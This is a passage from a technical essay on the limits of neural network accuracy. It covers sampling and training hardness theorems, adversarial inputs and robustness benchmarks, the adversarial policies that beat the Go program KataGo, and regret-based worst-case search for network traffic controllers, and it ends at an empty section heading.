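Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that deep learning is disqualified for problems that demand high uniform accuracy if the learner knows nothing about the target except that networks approximate it well. That condition rarely holds exactly in engineering. A designer usually knows at least how fast the quantities involved can change, and the direct count above shows how much such a limit on the slope helps.

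The theorems show only that each algorithm fails on at least one target in the class, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether such targets are typical. The random-bump result of Grohs and colleagues goes a little further, because a given set of samples will miss almost any bump of the right size when the target has many inputs. But a target that is just one narrow bump is itself unusual. Evidence that ordinary targets and trained networks contain spikes has to come from experiments, such as those in which Berner and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks.

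Knowledge about the target can remove the barrier. If a polynomial is known to approximate the target well, a developer can fit one from a manageable number of samples and then write it as a network. Berner and colleagues concede this but add that it is very different from deep learning in practice, because most of the network's coefficients would be fixed in advance. Adcock and Dexter's "practical existence theorem" uses a similar construction for very smooth targets. Symmetries and compositional structure may help in the same way if the developer has good reason to believe the target has them and builds them into the method.

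Targets like those in the proofs can occur in safety-critical tasks. The plant with 20 switches has such a bump, since no safe combination indicates which one is dangerous. If the samples do not include the dangerous combination, no learning algorithm can make up for its absence. An engineer with the plant's wiring diagram could find that combination without any samples, but the theorems do not cover this kind of knowledge because they restrict the learner to the target's values at a finite number of points.

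## Training: hardness theorems and controlled experiments

Training can miss a good network even when the samples determine the target completely. Nearly all training uses *gradient descent*, which changes the network in small steps meant to reduce the loss, but the slope of the loss at the current setting carries little information about better settings far away. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that fitting even a three-unit network to examples is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm can succeed on every set of examples unless many other problems believed to be intractable also have fast algorithms. But that theorem concerns the worst sets of examples, and most training runs do reduce the loss. Later work identified more specific obstacles.

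### Slow variation before fast variation

Take one input and a single hidden layer with so many ReLU units that their creases cover the interval evenly. If $a(c)$ is the output coefficient of the unit with its crease at $c$, the network computes

$$\phi(x)=\int a(c)\,\max(0,x-c)\,dc,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \phi''(x)=a(x).$$

The coefficient at each point equals the network's curvature there. The wave $\sin(kx)$ has curvature $-k^2\sin(kx)$, so a wave ten times as fast needs coefficients a hundred times as large. A faster wave also produces a weaker gradient, because the slope of the squared loss with respect to $a(c)$ is proportional to the error integrated twice, and each integration divides the amplitude of a wave of frequency $k$ by $k$. The two effects multiply, so apart from complications at the ends of the interval, an error of frequency $k$ shrinks at a rate proportional to $1/k^4$.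 Training usually moves the creases as well, which improves the rate to about $1/k^2$ as long as the coefficients stay close to their starting values.

Suppose that the target is $\sin x+\sin 10x$ over one full period. If the unit of training time is chosen so that the error in the slow wave shrinks like $e^{-t}$, the remaining error is

$$e^{-t}\sin x+e^{-t/100}\sin 10x.$$

At $t=4.6$, only 1 per cent of the slow wave is missing, compared with more than 95 per cent of the fast wave. The fast wave takes until $t=460$ to reach the same accuracy.

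An ordinary test would expose a wave that the network has failed to learn, because the omission raises the average error as well as the worst-case error. A narrow bump is more dangerous because it is a sum of many waves, most of them high-frequency, so the network learns it late in gradient descent. The bump also contributes so little to the loss that the developers may stop training before then.

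Rahaman and colleagues named this tendency *spectral bias* in 2019 and observed it in deep networks too. It helps by discouraging a network from oscillating unnecessarily between samples. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, provide some evidence of its drawback. They trained networks on $\log(\sin(10Kx)+2)+\sin(Kx)$ with $K=1$ and $K=10$. The errors were larger for $K=10$, where the function oscillates faster, and the trained weights were larger on average, as the argument above predicts. But a polynomial-based method also did worse for $K=10$, so gradient descent cannot account for all of the difficulty.

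Developers can counteract spectral bias by giving the network sines and cosines of the inputs as additional inputs, but they then have to guess which frequencies the target contains.

### Parity gives almost no gradient

Suppose a plant has $n$ switches, each set to $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct output is the product of the switches in some unknown subset $S$. This product, called the *parity* of the subset, is $-1$ if an odd number of those switches are set to $-1$.

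Three switches have eight possible settings and eight candidate subsets (counting the empty one). The parities of the subsets {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} differ by a factor of $x_3$, which is $-1$ in four of the eight settings, so they agree in exactly half of the settings. The same holds for any two different subsets. A learner that has correctly identified two of the three switches therefore scores no better than chance and has no indication that it is close.

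A small network can represent the function exactly. If $s$ is the number of switches at $-1$, then

$$\max(0,s)-2\max(0,s-1)+2\max(0,s-2)$$

equals 0, 1, 0, 1 for $s=0,1,2,3$. That takes three ReLU units, and parity on 20 switches takes 20.

Gradient descent has trouble finding these units. Write $\chi_S$ for the parity of $S$ and $g$ for the derivative of the network's output with respect to one coefficient. With squared loss averaged over all settings of the switches, the slope of the loss is

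$$2\,\mathrm{avg}[\phi\,g]-2\,\mathrm{avg}[\chi_S\,g].$$

Only the last term depends on $S$. Different parities have zero correlation with each other, and by Parseval's identity

$$\sum_S\big(\mathrm{avg}[\chi_S\,g]\big)^2=\mathrm{avg}[g^2].$$

The squared signals of the $2^n$ candidates add up to a fixed total, so the signal for a typical candidate is $2^{-n/2}$ times the typical size of $g$. That factor is 0.35 for three switches, about 0.001 for 20, and about $10^{-15}$ for 100, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. Sampling $m$ examples adds noise of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the signal stands out only when $m$ approaches $2^n$. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah published an argument of this kind in 2017. In their experiments, networks did no better than random guessing at around 30 bits.

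Unlike the samples in the sampling theorems, these contain enough information to identify $S$. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which switches belong to $S$. With 20 switches, thirty random examples almost always determine $S$, and a computer solves the equations instantly.

Prior knowledge helps here too. If we know that at most three of the 20 switches matter, only 1,351 candidates remain, and the typical signal can be as large as one part in 37.

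*Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* describes simulations with a related function, which multiplies bits in pairs and takes the parity of the products. A deep network can compute this function exactly with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one, but the compact deep network was much harder to train. Adding a few units, mainly in the first hidden layer, made training easier. Designing the first layer around the pairing made the extra units unnecessary.

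### Statistical queries

The parity argument extends to any method that uses only averages over the data. In the *statistical query* model, the learner chooses a function $h$ with values between $-1$ and 1 and receives the average of $h(x,u(x))$, where $u$ is the target. This average may be off by up to a tolerance $\tau$.

By Parseval's identity, at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can shift the average by more than $\tau$. The oracle may return the same answer for all the others, so each query eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates out of $2^n$. With 60 switches and a tolerance of 0.001, the learner needs about $10^{12}$ queries.

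Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks in 2022. As Berner and colleagues report, the target networks have two hidden layers and a width polynomial in the number of inputs $d$. To learn all of them to a small $L^2$ error, a statistical-query algorithm needs either a number of samples that grows faster than any power of $d$ or query answers whose permitted error shrinks faster than any power of $1/d$. So even when only the average error has to be small, and a moderate number of samples is enough in principle, finding the network may take too long.

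The statistical-query model assumes that the errors in the answers can be as unhelpful as the tolerance allows, whereas ordinary sampling noise is random. Berner and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches, is strictly speaking not a statistical-query algorithm. Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that, with small enough batches and precise enough arithmetic, stochastic gradient descent can in principle do more than any statistical-query algorithm. Chen and colleagues also proved a theorem for learners that see exact individual outputs. It rules out fast learning of constant-depth ReLU networks with normally distributed inputs, provided that certain unproven conjectures from cryptography are true.

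### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Some hardness results hold even for algorithms with unlimited computing time. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved the best-known one in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2022). They considered problems such as reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, where the correct output solves an optimisation problem.

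A much simpler problem than theirs shows how the difficulty arises. The task is to take a measurement $y$ and coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ close to 1, and find the numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ that satisfy $a_1z_1+a_2z_2=y$ and have the smallest $|z_1|+|z_2|$. If $a_1$ is larger, the answer is $(y/a_1,0)$, and if $a_2$ is larger, it is $(0,y/a_2)$. In both cases, a network with one nonzero weight computes the answer for every $y$, and small changes in $y$ barely change the answer.

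Suppose the algorithm must construct this network from the digits of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and can read any finite number of them. If both coefficients read 1.000… as far as it has read, it must still stop at some point and output a network, although the unread digits could make either coefficient the larger one. For $y=1$, the right answer is close to $(1,0)$ in one case and to $(0,1)$ in the other, and no output is close to both. Making random choices would not help much, because an algorithm cannot be right with probability above one half in both cases.

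Colbrook and colleagues' theorem has the same structure. For any whole number $K>2$, there are classes of problems for which stable and accurate networks exist, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute such a network to $K$ correct digits with probability above one half. An algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, but it may need arbitrarily many training examples. A limited number is enough for $K-2$ digits. The theorem assumes that the algorithm receives the data as approximations, as precise as it needs, and that it must succeed on every problem in the class.

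*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) extends the impossibility to classification. It proves that some networks exist that approximately minimise standard cost functions, but that no randomised algorithm can compute them with probability better than one half. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) contains a related theorem about the weights that minimise the loss of a certain shallow network. That theorem doesn't rule out computing a good approximation to the function, since very different weights can produce almost the same outputs.

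The same line of work also has positive results. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on medical scanners, reports that this work shows an algorithm can compute stable and accurate networks under certain conditions. One condition is "sparsity in levels", which roughly means that an image has few significant components at each scale of detail.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok showed in 2025 that the restrictions disappear, or become less severe, in *quantised* settings, where numbers can take only certain separated values. In the example above, an algorithm that receives $a_1$ and $a_2$ as exact multiples of 0.001 can compare them. If the weights are also limited to finitely many values, it can try every network, but this may be far too slow, since a network with 136 coefficients of 8 bits each has about $10^{327}$ possible settings. Rounding also does not make the original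 measurements more accurate. If the true $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ by less than the measurement error, the computer may compute an exact answer from the wrong values.

### Stability may require a larger network

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about networks of fixed size. They consider classifiers that assign each point of a cube with at least two dimensions to one of two classes. For certain classification functions, and for any perturbation size $\varepsilon$ however small, there are distributions of inputs for which three things are true with probability above $1-p$:

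- some ReLU network of the chosen size classifies all $r$ training examples and $s$ validation examples correctly,
- for every network of that size, a single perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$, affecting at most two inputs, leads to errors near at least $q$ of these examples,
- a network of a different size is correct at all the examples and in a small box around each of them.

The theorem requires enough examples relative to the widths $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$ of the hidden layers:

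$$r+s\;\ge\;C\max\Big\{p^{-3},\;q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\}.$$

Bastounis and colleagues attribute the instability to features that correlate well with the correct class but are unstable. For example, suppose the correct class alternates faster and faster as the first input approaches zero, while the second input is a millionth higher for one class than for the other. A network can classify all the examples using only the second input, but then a shift of a millionth in that input reverses its answers. A network that relies on the first input needs a crease for nearly every alternation in the data, so it has to grow as examples are added.

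Therefore, for these problems, neither more data nor any change to the training procedure, including training on deliberately perturbed examples, makes a network of fixed size both accurate and stable.

The theorem shows that fixed-size networks can be unstable for a fundamental reason, but it probably doesn't explain most of the instabilities that engineers meet. With two hidden layers of 9 units each and $q=1$, it applies from about $1{,}000\,C$ examples. For the 22-layer network that Berner and colleagues fitted to the rippled wave, it requires about $10^{54}\,C$, far more than any dataset contains. The box in which the stable network is guaranteed to be correct is also tiny, with a half-width of $(Cn)^{-4}$, where $n=\max(r,s)/p$. With 1,000 training examples, a smaller validation set, $p=0.1$ and $C=1$, the half-width is $10^{-16}$.

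### Trained networks against polynomials

Adcock and Dexter compared trained networks with *compressed sensing*, one of the best methods for approximating smooth functions. It represents the target as a sum of about 3,000 polynomials with unknown coefficients. It takes up to about 1,000 samples and, from the sets of coefficients that match them, selects the one with the smallest weighted sum of absolute values. This works because a smooth function needs only a few large coefficients.

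Adcock and Dexter trained ordinary ReLU networks to approximate targets given by known formulas with one to eight inputs. They used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and trained each network design at each sample size on 20 random sets of samples. They measured the relative $L^2$ error, which is the $L^2$ error divided by the size of the target. For targets with eight inputs, they tested on nearly 1.9 million points.

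| Target | Compressed sensing | Best trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| very smooth, 8 inputs | nearly 8 correct digits | about 3 correct digits |
| less smooth, 8 inputs | error of about 0.02 | about a fifth of that |
| jump from 0 to 1 across a plane, 2 or 4 inputs | does not converge | at most 2 correct digits |

Theory suggests that networks can match compressed sensing on the very smooth function $\exp(-(\cos x_1+\dots+\cos x_8)/64)$, but the trained networks fell short by a factor of roughly 100,000.

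The stopping rule explains part of this. In single precision, training stopped once the mean squared error on the samples reached $5\times10^{-7}$, a typical error of 0.0007, so we could expect only about three correct digits. The double-precision runs, which covered only some of the targets, are better evidence. Their tolerance corresponds to a typical error of about $2\times10^{-8}$ on the samples, but accuracy on the test points still rarely exceeded four digits. In such cases, gradient descent selected a network that is inaccurate between the samples, out of the many that fit them.

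The jump shows the opposite problem, in which training stops too far from a good network that is known to exist. A ReLU network with five nonzero weights can approximate the jump to an $L^2$ error of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with weights as large as $1/\varepsilon$, so an error of 0.001 requires weights as large as a million. Adcock and Dexter started training from small weights and shrank the step size over time, and the weights never grew large enough.

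The comparison favours compressed sensing in one respect, because Adcock and Dexter set its tolerance using the target's true coefficients, which a user would not know. They also started all the networks from the same random seed and tested only one type of network, so other designs might do better.

They chose an average error so that they could use one measure for both smooth and discontinuous targets. The figures therefore understate the danger of isolated failures. One network with 20 hidden layers of 200 units, trained to the full tolerance on noiseless data, had a spike near $x=0.2334$. A network with 800 units per layer had spikes throughout the interval.

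### 8,640 students

Berner and colleagues measured the worst-case error directly. Their targets were 40 random five-layer "teacher" networks with a width of 32. They trained five-layer "student" networks with widths of 32, 512 or 2,048 on the teachers' outputs, so every student could represent its teacher exactly. They varied the number of inputs (one or three), the sample size (100 to 100,000), the batch size and the random seed across 8,640 training runs in total.

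For each sample size, they reported the result of the best combination of width and batch size on its hardest teacher, averaged over three seeds. The $L^\infty$ error was clearly larger than the $L^1$ and $L^2$ errors. For the one-input teacher with spikes between its 100 samples, the $L^1$ error was 0.00024, the $L^2$ error 0.00039 and the $L^\infty$ error 0.0027.

The teachers' coefficients were random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas the sampling theorems use targets deliberately built to have bumps. The experiment therefore shows that targets can have troublesome spikes by chance. But random teachers may not resemble the relationships engineers want to model.

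More samples reduced the average errors, but with one input variable the worst-case error seemed to level off. The training algorithm is a more likely cause than missing information, because with 100,000 random samples on an interval of length 1, the largest gap is about 0.0001, which leaves little room for a spike between samples.

Berner and colleagues used the same number of test points as for the rippled wave. With three inputs, that is equivalent to only 256 points along each axis, so the true worst-case error could be higher than they measured.

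### A guarantee for smooth targets

Adcock and Dexter prove that training can achieve a small worst-case error for some targets. Suppose that the target is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, and that it extends to a suitable region of complex numbers around the cube. Then there are a class of ReLU networks and a loss function for which, with high probability over $m$ random samples, every network that minimises the loss satisfies

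$$\max_x|f(x)-\phi(x)|\;\le\;C\exp\big(-\gamma\,s^{1/d}\big),$$

where $s$ is roughly $\sqrt m$, apart from logarithmic factors, and $C$ and $\gamma$ depend on the target and the number of inputs $d$. This is the practical existence theorem mentioned in the previous section. It supplies a training procedure along with the network.

The error falls quickly when $d$, the number of inputs, is small. Doubling the number of correct digits takes about $4^d$ times as many samples, which is 16 times as many for two inputs and 65,536 times as many for eight.

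Unlike networks in ordinary use, these have hidden layers that the designer fixes in advance to compute approximate polynomials. Training adjusts only the output weights, so it amounts to compressed sensing inside a network. The loss has no poor local minima, and the spikes seen in fully trained networks do not appear. But Adcock and Dexter do not expect the procedure to outperform compressed sensing, and, like compressed sensing, it performs poorly on jumps. They do not claim that it is practical or numerically stable.

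*Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to smooth functions of infinitely many inputs, some more important than others. The networks achieve a nearly optimal rate for the $L^2$ error, but the theorem allows a width of order $m^{3+\log_2 m}$, or about $10^{39}$ units for 1,000 samples. Removing unimportant units after training reduces this to order $m^2$, or about a million. Adcock and colleagues accept that the gap remains for fully trained networks, where current methods of analysis give error rates of $m^{-1/2}$ at best.

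### Training to high precision

Other researchers have reduced the error of fully trained networks by improving the training. In *Multi-stage neural networks*, Wang and Lai (2024) train several networks in sequence, each after the first learning the error left by the earlier ones. They magnify that error to an ordinary size and rescale the inputs to suit its faster variation. This counteracts spectral bias, and the sum of the networks can approach the limit of double-precision arithmetic. Wang and colleagues (2025) found solutions of equations from fluid dynamics with a training algorithm that takes the curvature of the loss into account. Some of the solutions came close to double precision.

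For smooth functions of one or two inputs, such methods can reduce both the worst-case and the average error, and a dense grid of test points can confirm the reduction. For the fluid problems, a computer can also check the equation at any number of points. Where each sample requires a physical experiment, or the target has ten inputs, better optimisation mainly makes the network fit the available samples more closely. Adcock and Dexter's double-precision runs show that a closer fit can do little to reduce the error between samples.

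### From toy functions to large systems

When a network is trained on a known formula, researchers can measure its error at any input. For a system that interprets camera images, nobody can write down the correct output for every input, so the worst-case error is unknown. A low training loss does not ensure accuracy everywhere, as a single spike in a one-input network shows, and it is no safer to assume that it does for larger networks.

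Toy functions cannot show how often large systems fail. Adcock and Dexter trained on about 1,000 samples, while the image collection ImageNet contains 14 million labelled images. Their samples were also spread evenly over a cube, whereas photographs occupy a small, highly structured part of the space of possible images, and the correct output may barely change in most directions. This could make spikes rarer than in the toy experiments. But a large number of inputs also creates more places where spikes could go undetected. Making the network larger does not reliably help either, since some of Adcock and Dexter's wider and deeper networks performed worse than smaller ones.

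Some safety-critical networks are not much larger than the toy networks in controlled experiments. Networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions can have as few as five inputs, so the experiments are a fairly direct warning about them. For networks with thousands of inputs, engineers have to search the actual system for inputs that make it fail.

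## Searching for inputs that make a network fail

Engineers can look for a network's worst errors by using earlier test results to choose each new input. If they find an input where the error is 0.8, the worst-case error is at least 0.8, however small the average error is. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. A series of random tests without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate, by the rule of three, but a search sets no such limit because its inputs are not a random sample. For the same reason, a search that finds a failure does not show how often similar inputs occur in use.

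### Training in reverse

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody found by deliberate search because it makes the network fail. The most common search is training in reverse. Training keeps the examples fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss, while the search keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it. It starts from an input $x$ with a known correct output $y$ and repeats the step

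$$x\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\phi(x),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla_x$ is its slope with respect to each number in the input, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps each number within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the correct output is still $y$, so nobody has to work it out again.

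Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a network multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. The search raises every number that has a positive weight by 8/255 (about 0.03) and lowers the others by the same amount. Each change moves the output by only 0.0003, but all the changes move it in the same direction and add up to 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the output by 0.017. Deep networks are not linear, but over such short distances they are often close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

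The *robust error* is the largest loss within distance $\varepsilon$ of each input, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the ordinary average error. For larger $\varepsilon$ it is stricter, but it still averages over starting points, so a few very fragile inputs barely affect it. The formula also assumes that the correct output is the same everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of a starting point, which is false near a jump in the target, such as at the current where a protective relay trips.

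Researchers can rarely compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network, so they use the largest loss that a search finds, which can underestimate the robust error. A gradient search can stop at a local maximum lower than the true one, or fail to move at all. For example, if a network is exact except for a narrow three-unit bump like the one in the first section, its error has zero slope everywhere outside the bump, so a search that starts there never moves.

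Defences can hide failures from a search in a similar way. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences and found that seven of them relied on making the gradients useless. They adapted their searches and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, describes a continuing cycle in which each defence responds to specific attacks and then fails against a different one.

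### Robust accuracy in 2026

The standard benchmark for robustness is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacks may change each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by up to 8/255, a change people hardly notice. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the attacks. The measured value is an upper limit on the true one, since a stronger attack could only lower it.

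*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 98 networks from a public leaderboard, all designed to withstand such attacks, with the best ordinary networks.

| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| best ordinary network | 99.5% | not reported |
| most robust network | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| average of the 98 networks | 87.5% | 53.4% |

The most robust network misclassifies about 640 of 10,000 unaltered test images, and the attacks make it misclassify roughly 1,830 more. The same attacks usually reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to near zero. On ImageNet, where the photographs are larger and the attacks may change them only half as much, 30 robust networks average 73.1 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs and 46.7 per cent under attack. The best ordinary network reaches 91 per cent accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

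The robust networks date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network in first place on the same leaderboard, so it is unsettled which network is most robust. The comparison with the best ordinary network also overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because that ordinary network has a stronger design. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, Bunzel finds an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

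Most of these networks are robust because of *adversarial training*. At each training step, the developers run an attack on the examples and train the network on the altered versions. This lowers the robust error directly, but each step takes several times more computation than in ordinary training.

### Why accurate networks break so easily

One explanation is that robust learning needs more data. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple model with two classes of images. Each image is a randomly noisy copy of either a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s or its opposite, depending on the class.

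In an example with 10,000-pixel images and noise with a standard deviation of 5, a learner that has seen only one image can use that image's pixel values as weights. This classifier misclassifies only about one new image in 17,000 because, although its weights are mostly noise, the noise cancels over 10,000 pixels. An attacker who may shift each pixel by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can choose the direction of every shift so that their effects add up, and the classifier is then wrong almost every time. If the learner instead uses the average of 16 images as weights, the classifier is right almost every time under the same attack.

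Schmidt and colleagues showed that the gap between the number of training examples needed for robustness and for ordinary accuracy widens as images get larger. If the noise increases with the number of pixels $d$ so that one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, every learning algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples to be robust, apart from a logarithmic factor.

A robust network may also need to be larger. About $n$ coefficients are usually enough to fit $n$ examples. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy examples with a function that changes slowly takes about $nd$ coefficients, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. If a function with $p$ coefficients fits the examples with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in input, must be at least of the order of $\sqrt{nd/p}$. CIFAR-10 has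 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would take about 150 million coefficients. A fit with 50,000 coefficients would be about 55 times steeper.

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem assumes that the inputs spread out in all $d$ directions. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so the network size they require is probably smaller. Size is also not sufficient, since the 22-layer network in the first section had 51 coefficients for every example and still had a spike after training.

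Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on features that predict well but that small changes to the input easily disrupt. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified about 63 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify real photographs. Ordinary training uses such patterns because they reduce the average error. Bastounis and colleagues' instability theorem, described in the previous section, depends on the same kind of feature.

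The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the fragility. All three concern small changes to an input, and engineers often object that such changes never occur naturally.

The objection is largely right about imperceptible changes to pixels. In the linear example, random noise would have to produce a deviation more than 50 times its typical size to match the deliberate attack, and dirt on a lens does not line up with a network's weights. But the objection fails where an opponent adapts to the network or where engineers search only among conditions that can occur.

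### Amateurs against KataGo

In the board game Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The strongest publicly available program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. When the search examines more than about 128 positions per move, KataGo is stronger than any human.

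Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could play only legal moves, and it could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. The result of a game shows which program played worse, so nobody had to know the correct move in any position.

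The first attacker beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9 per cent of games, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by causing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After KataGo's last move, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent, when the true figure was 1.2 per cent. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost every game.

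They repeated the search against the corrected program and found a different weakness. The new attacker, trained with 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures it. Against the original KataGo, it won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

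The attacker is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, the team's record of these matches. The attacker beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups.

People can exploit this weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a team member who the Financial Times said was one level below the top amateur ranking, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He built a small group, let the program surround it, then surrounded the program's ring of stones and closed in before the program responded. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on a popular Go server, and in the other game he captured the ring but lost on points. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Wang and colleagues report that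 other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

### What later defences achieved

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began using positions with rings of stones as the starting point for a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, using about half as much computing as its original training. The attacker then won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

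In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Wins for a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| a different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

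All three attackers used variants of the ring, each of which a person can counter about as easily as the original. After nine rounds of practice, the defended network reliably beat every attacker it had trained against but still often lost to the next one. Another attacker, which used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096.

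The defences did make attacks harder, and so did more search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 per cent when the network searched 4,096 positions to 27 per cent when it searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues conclude that stopping a fixed attack takes little computing. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Producing the collection would take a lot of computing, since finding the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as defending against them.

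KataGo's vulnerability challenges the view that more skill brings robustness, because KataGo is far better than any human and can generate as many practice games as it needs. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, suggests that it lacks data on rings. They seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so practice leaves many flaws in how it judges them, and each attacker finds one or two. The vision transformer's failure supports this explanation because it rules out the network's design as the sole cause.

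The pattern also appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer with about 96 per cent accuracy. A trained attacker succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. Adversarial training cut this to 16 per cent and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, but a newly trained attacker found another weak spot.

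### Searching only feasible conditions

Many safety-critical systems have no opponent but can still meet bad conditions by chance. A search is useful for these systems if it covers only conditions that can occur. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents such a search, called REGUARD, for neural networks that manage computer traffic. These include Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. A failure in any of them means a stalled video or a slow transfer, but each one, like a controller for brakes or voltage, acts repeatedly on a system that its earlier actions have changed.

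The pixel method does not suit such controllers. Sage receives 69 measurements, and a gradient search that changed them freely could produce combinations that are impossible on a real link, such as full use and heavy losses from the queue without congestion. REGUARD therefore changes the conditions outside the controller, such as bandwidth, delay and packet loss, and uses an emulator or simulator to determine what the controller would measure. Operators set limits on these conditions, such as how fast the bandwidth may change.

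A search for the lowest performance would mostly find outages in which every controller fails. REGUARD looks for the largest avoidable loss instead. Let $e$ be a sequence of conditions, $J(\pi;e)$ the performance of the learned controller $\pi$ under them, and $\Pi$ a set of alternative controllers. The *regret* is

$$R(e)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}J(\pi';e)-J(\pi;e).$$

Ideally, $\Pi$ would contain the best possible controller, but nobody can compute it, so REGUARD uses the best of several established methods instead. For Sage, these are BBR, Cubic and NewReno. The best possible controller would do at least as well, so the measured regret is a lower bound on the avoidable loss. A separate program learns to pick the conditions step by step, with the regret as its reward.

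Hè and colleagues prove that the regret of the sequence they find is within $a+b$ of the largest possible, where $a$ is the shortfall of the search and $b$ the shortfall of the established methods. Nobody knows how large $a$ is for a search of this kind, so the theorem does not show how much worse the worst case could be. The sequence still proves a lower bound on the largest possible regret.

The avoidable losses ranged from 43 to 64 per cent of achievable performance. Sage lost an average of 63.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent on ordinary traffic. On one fast link that occasionally dropped packets, BBR ran near full capacity, while Sage slowed sharply after each packet loss and delivered 94 per cent less data.

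Park's average loss was 43.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent on ordinary workloads. It failed when many small jobs followed a burst of large ones, because it sent 97 per cent of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers were idle. An average over ordinary workloads hides this flaw, because on those workloads Park sends only 5.6 per cent of all jobs to the slow server that it overloads in the worst cases.

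### Correcting the controller while it runs

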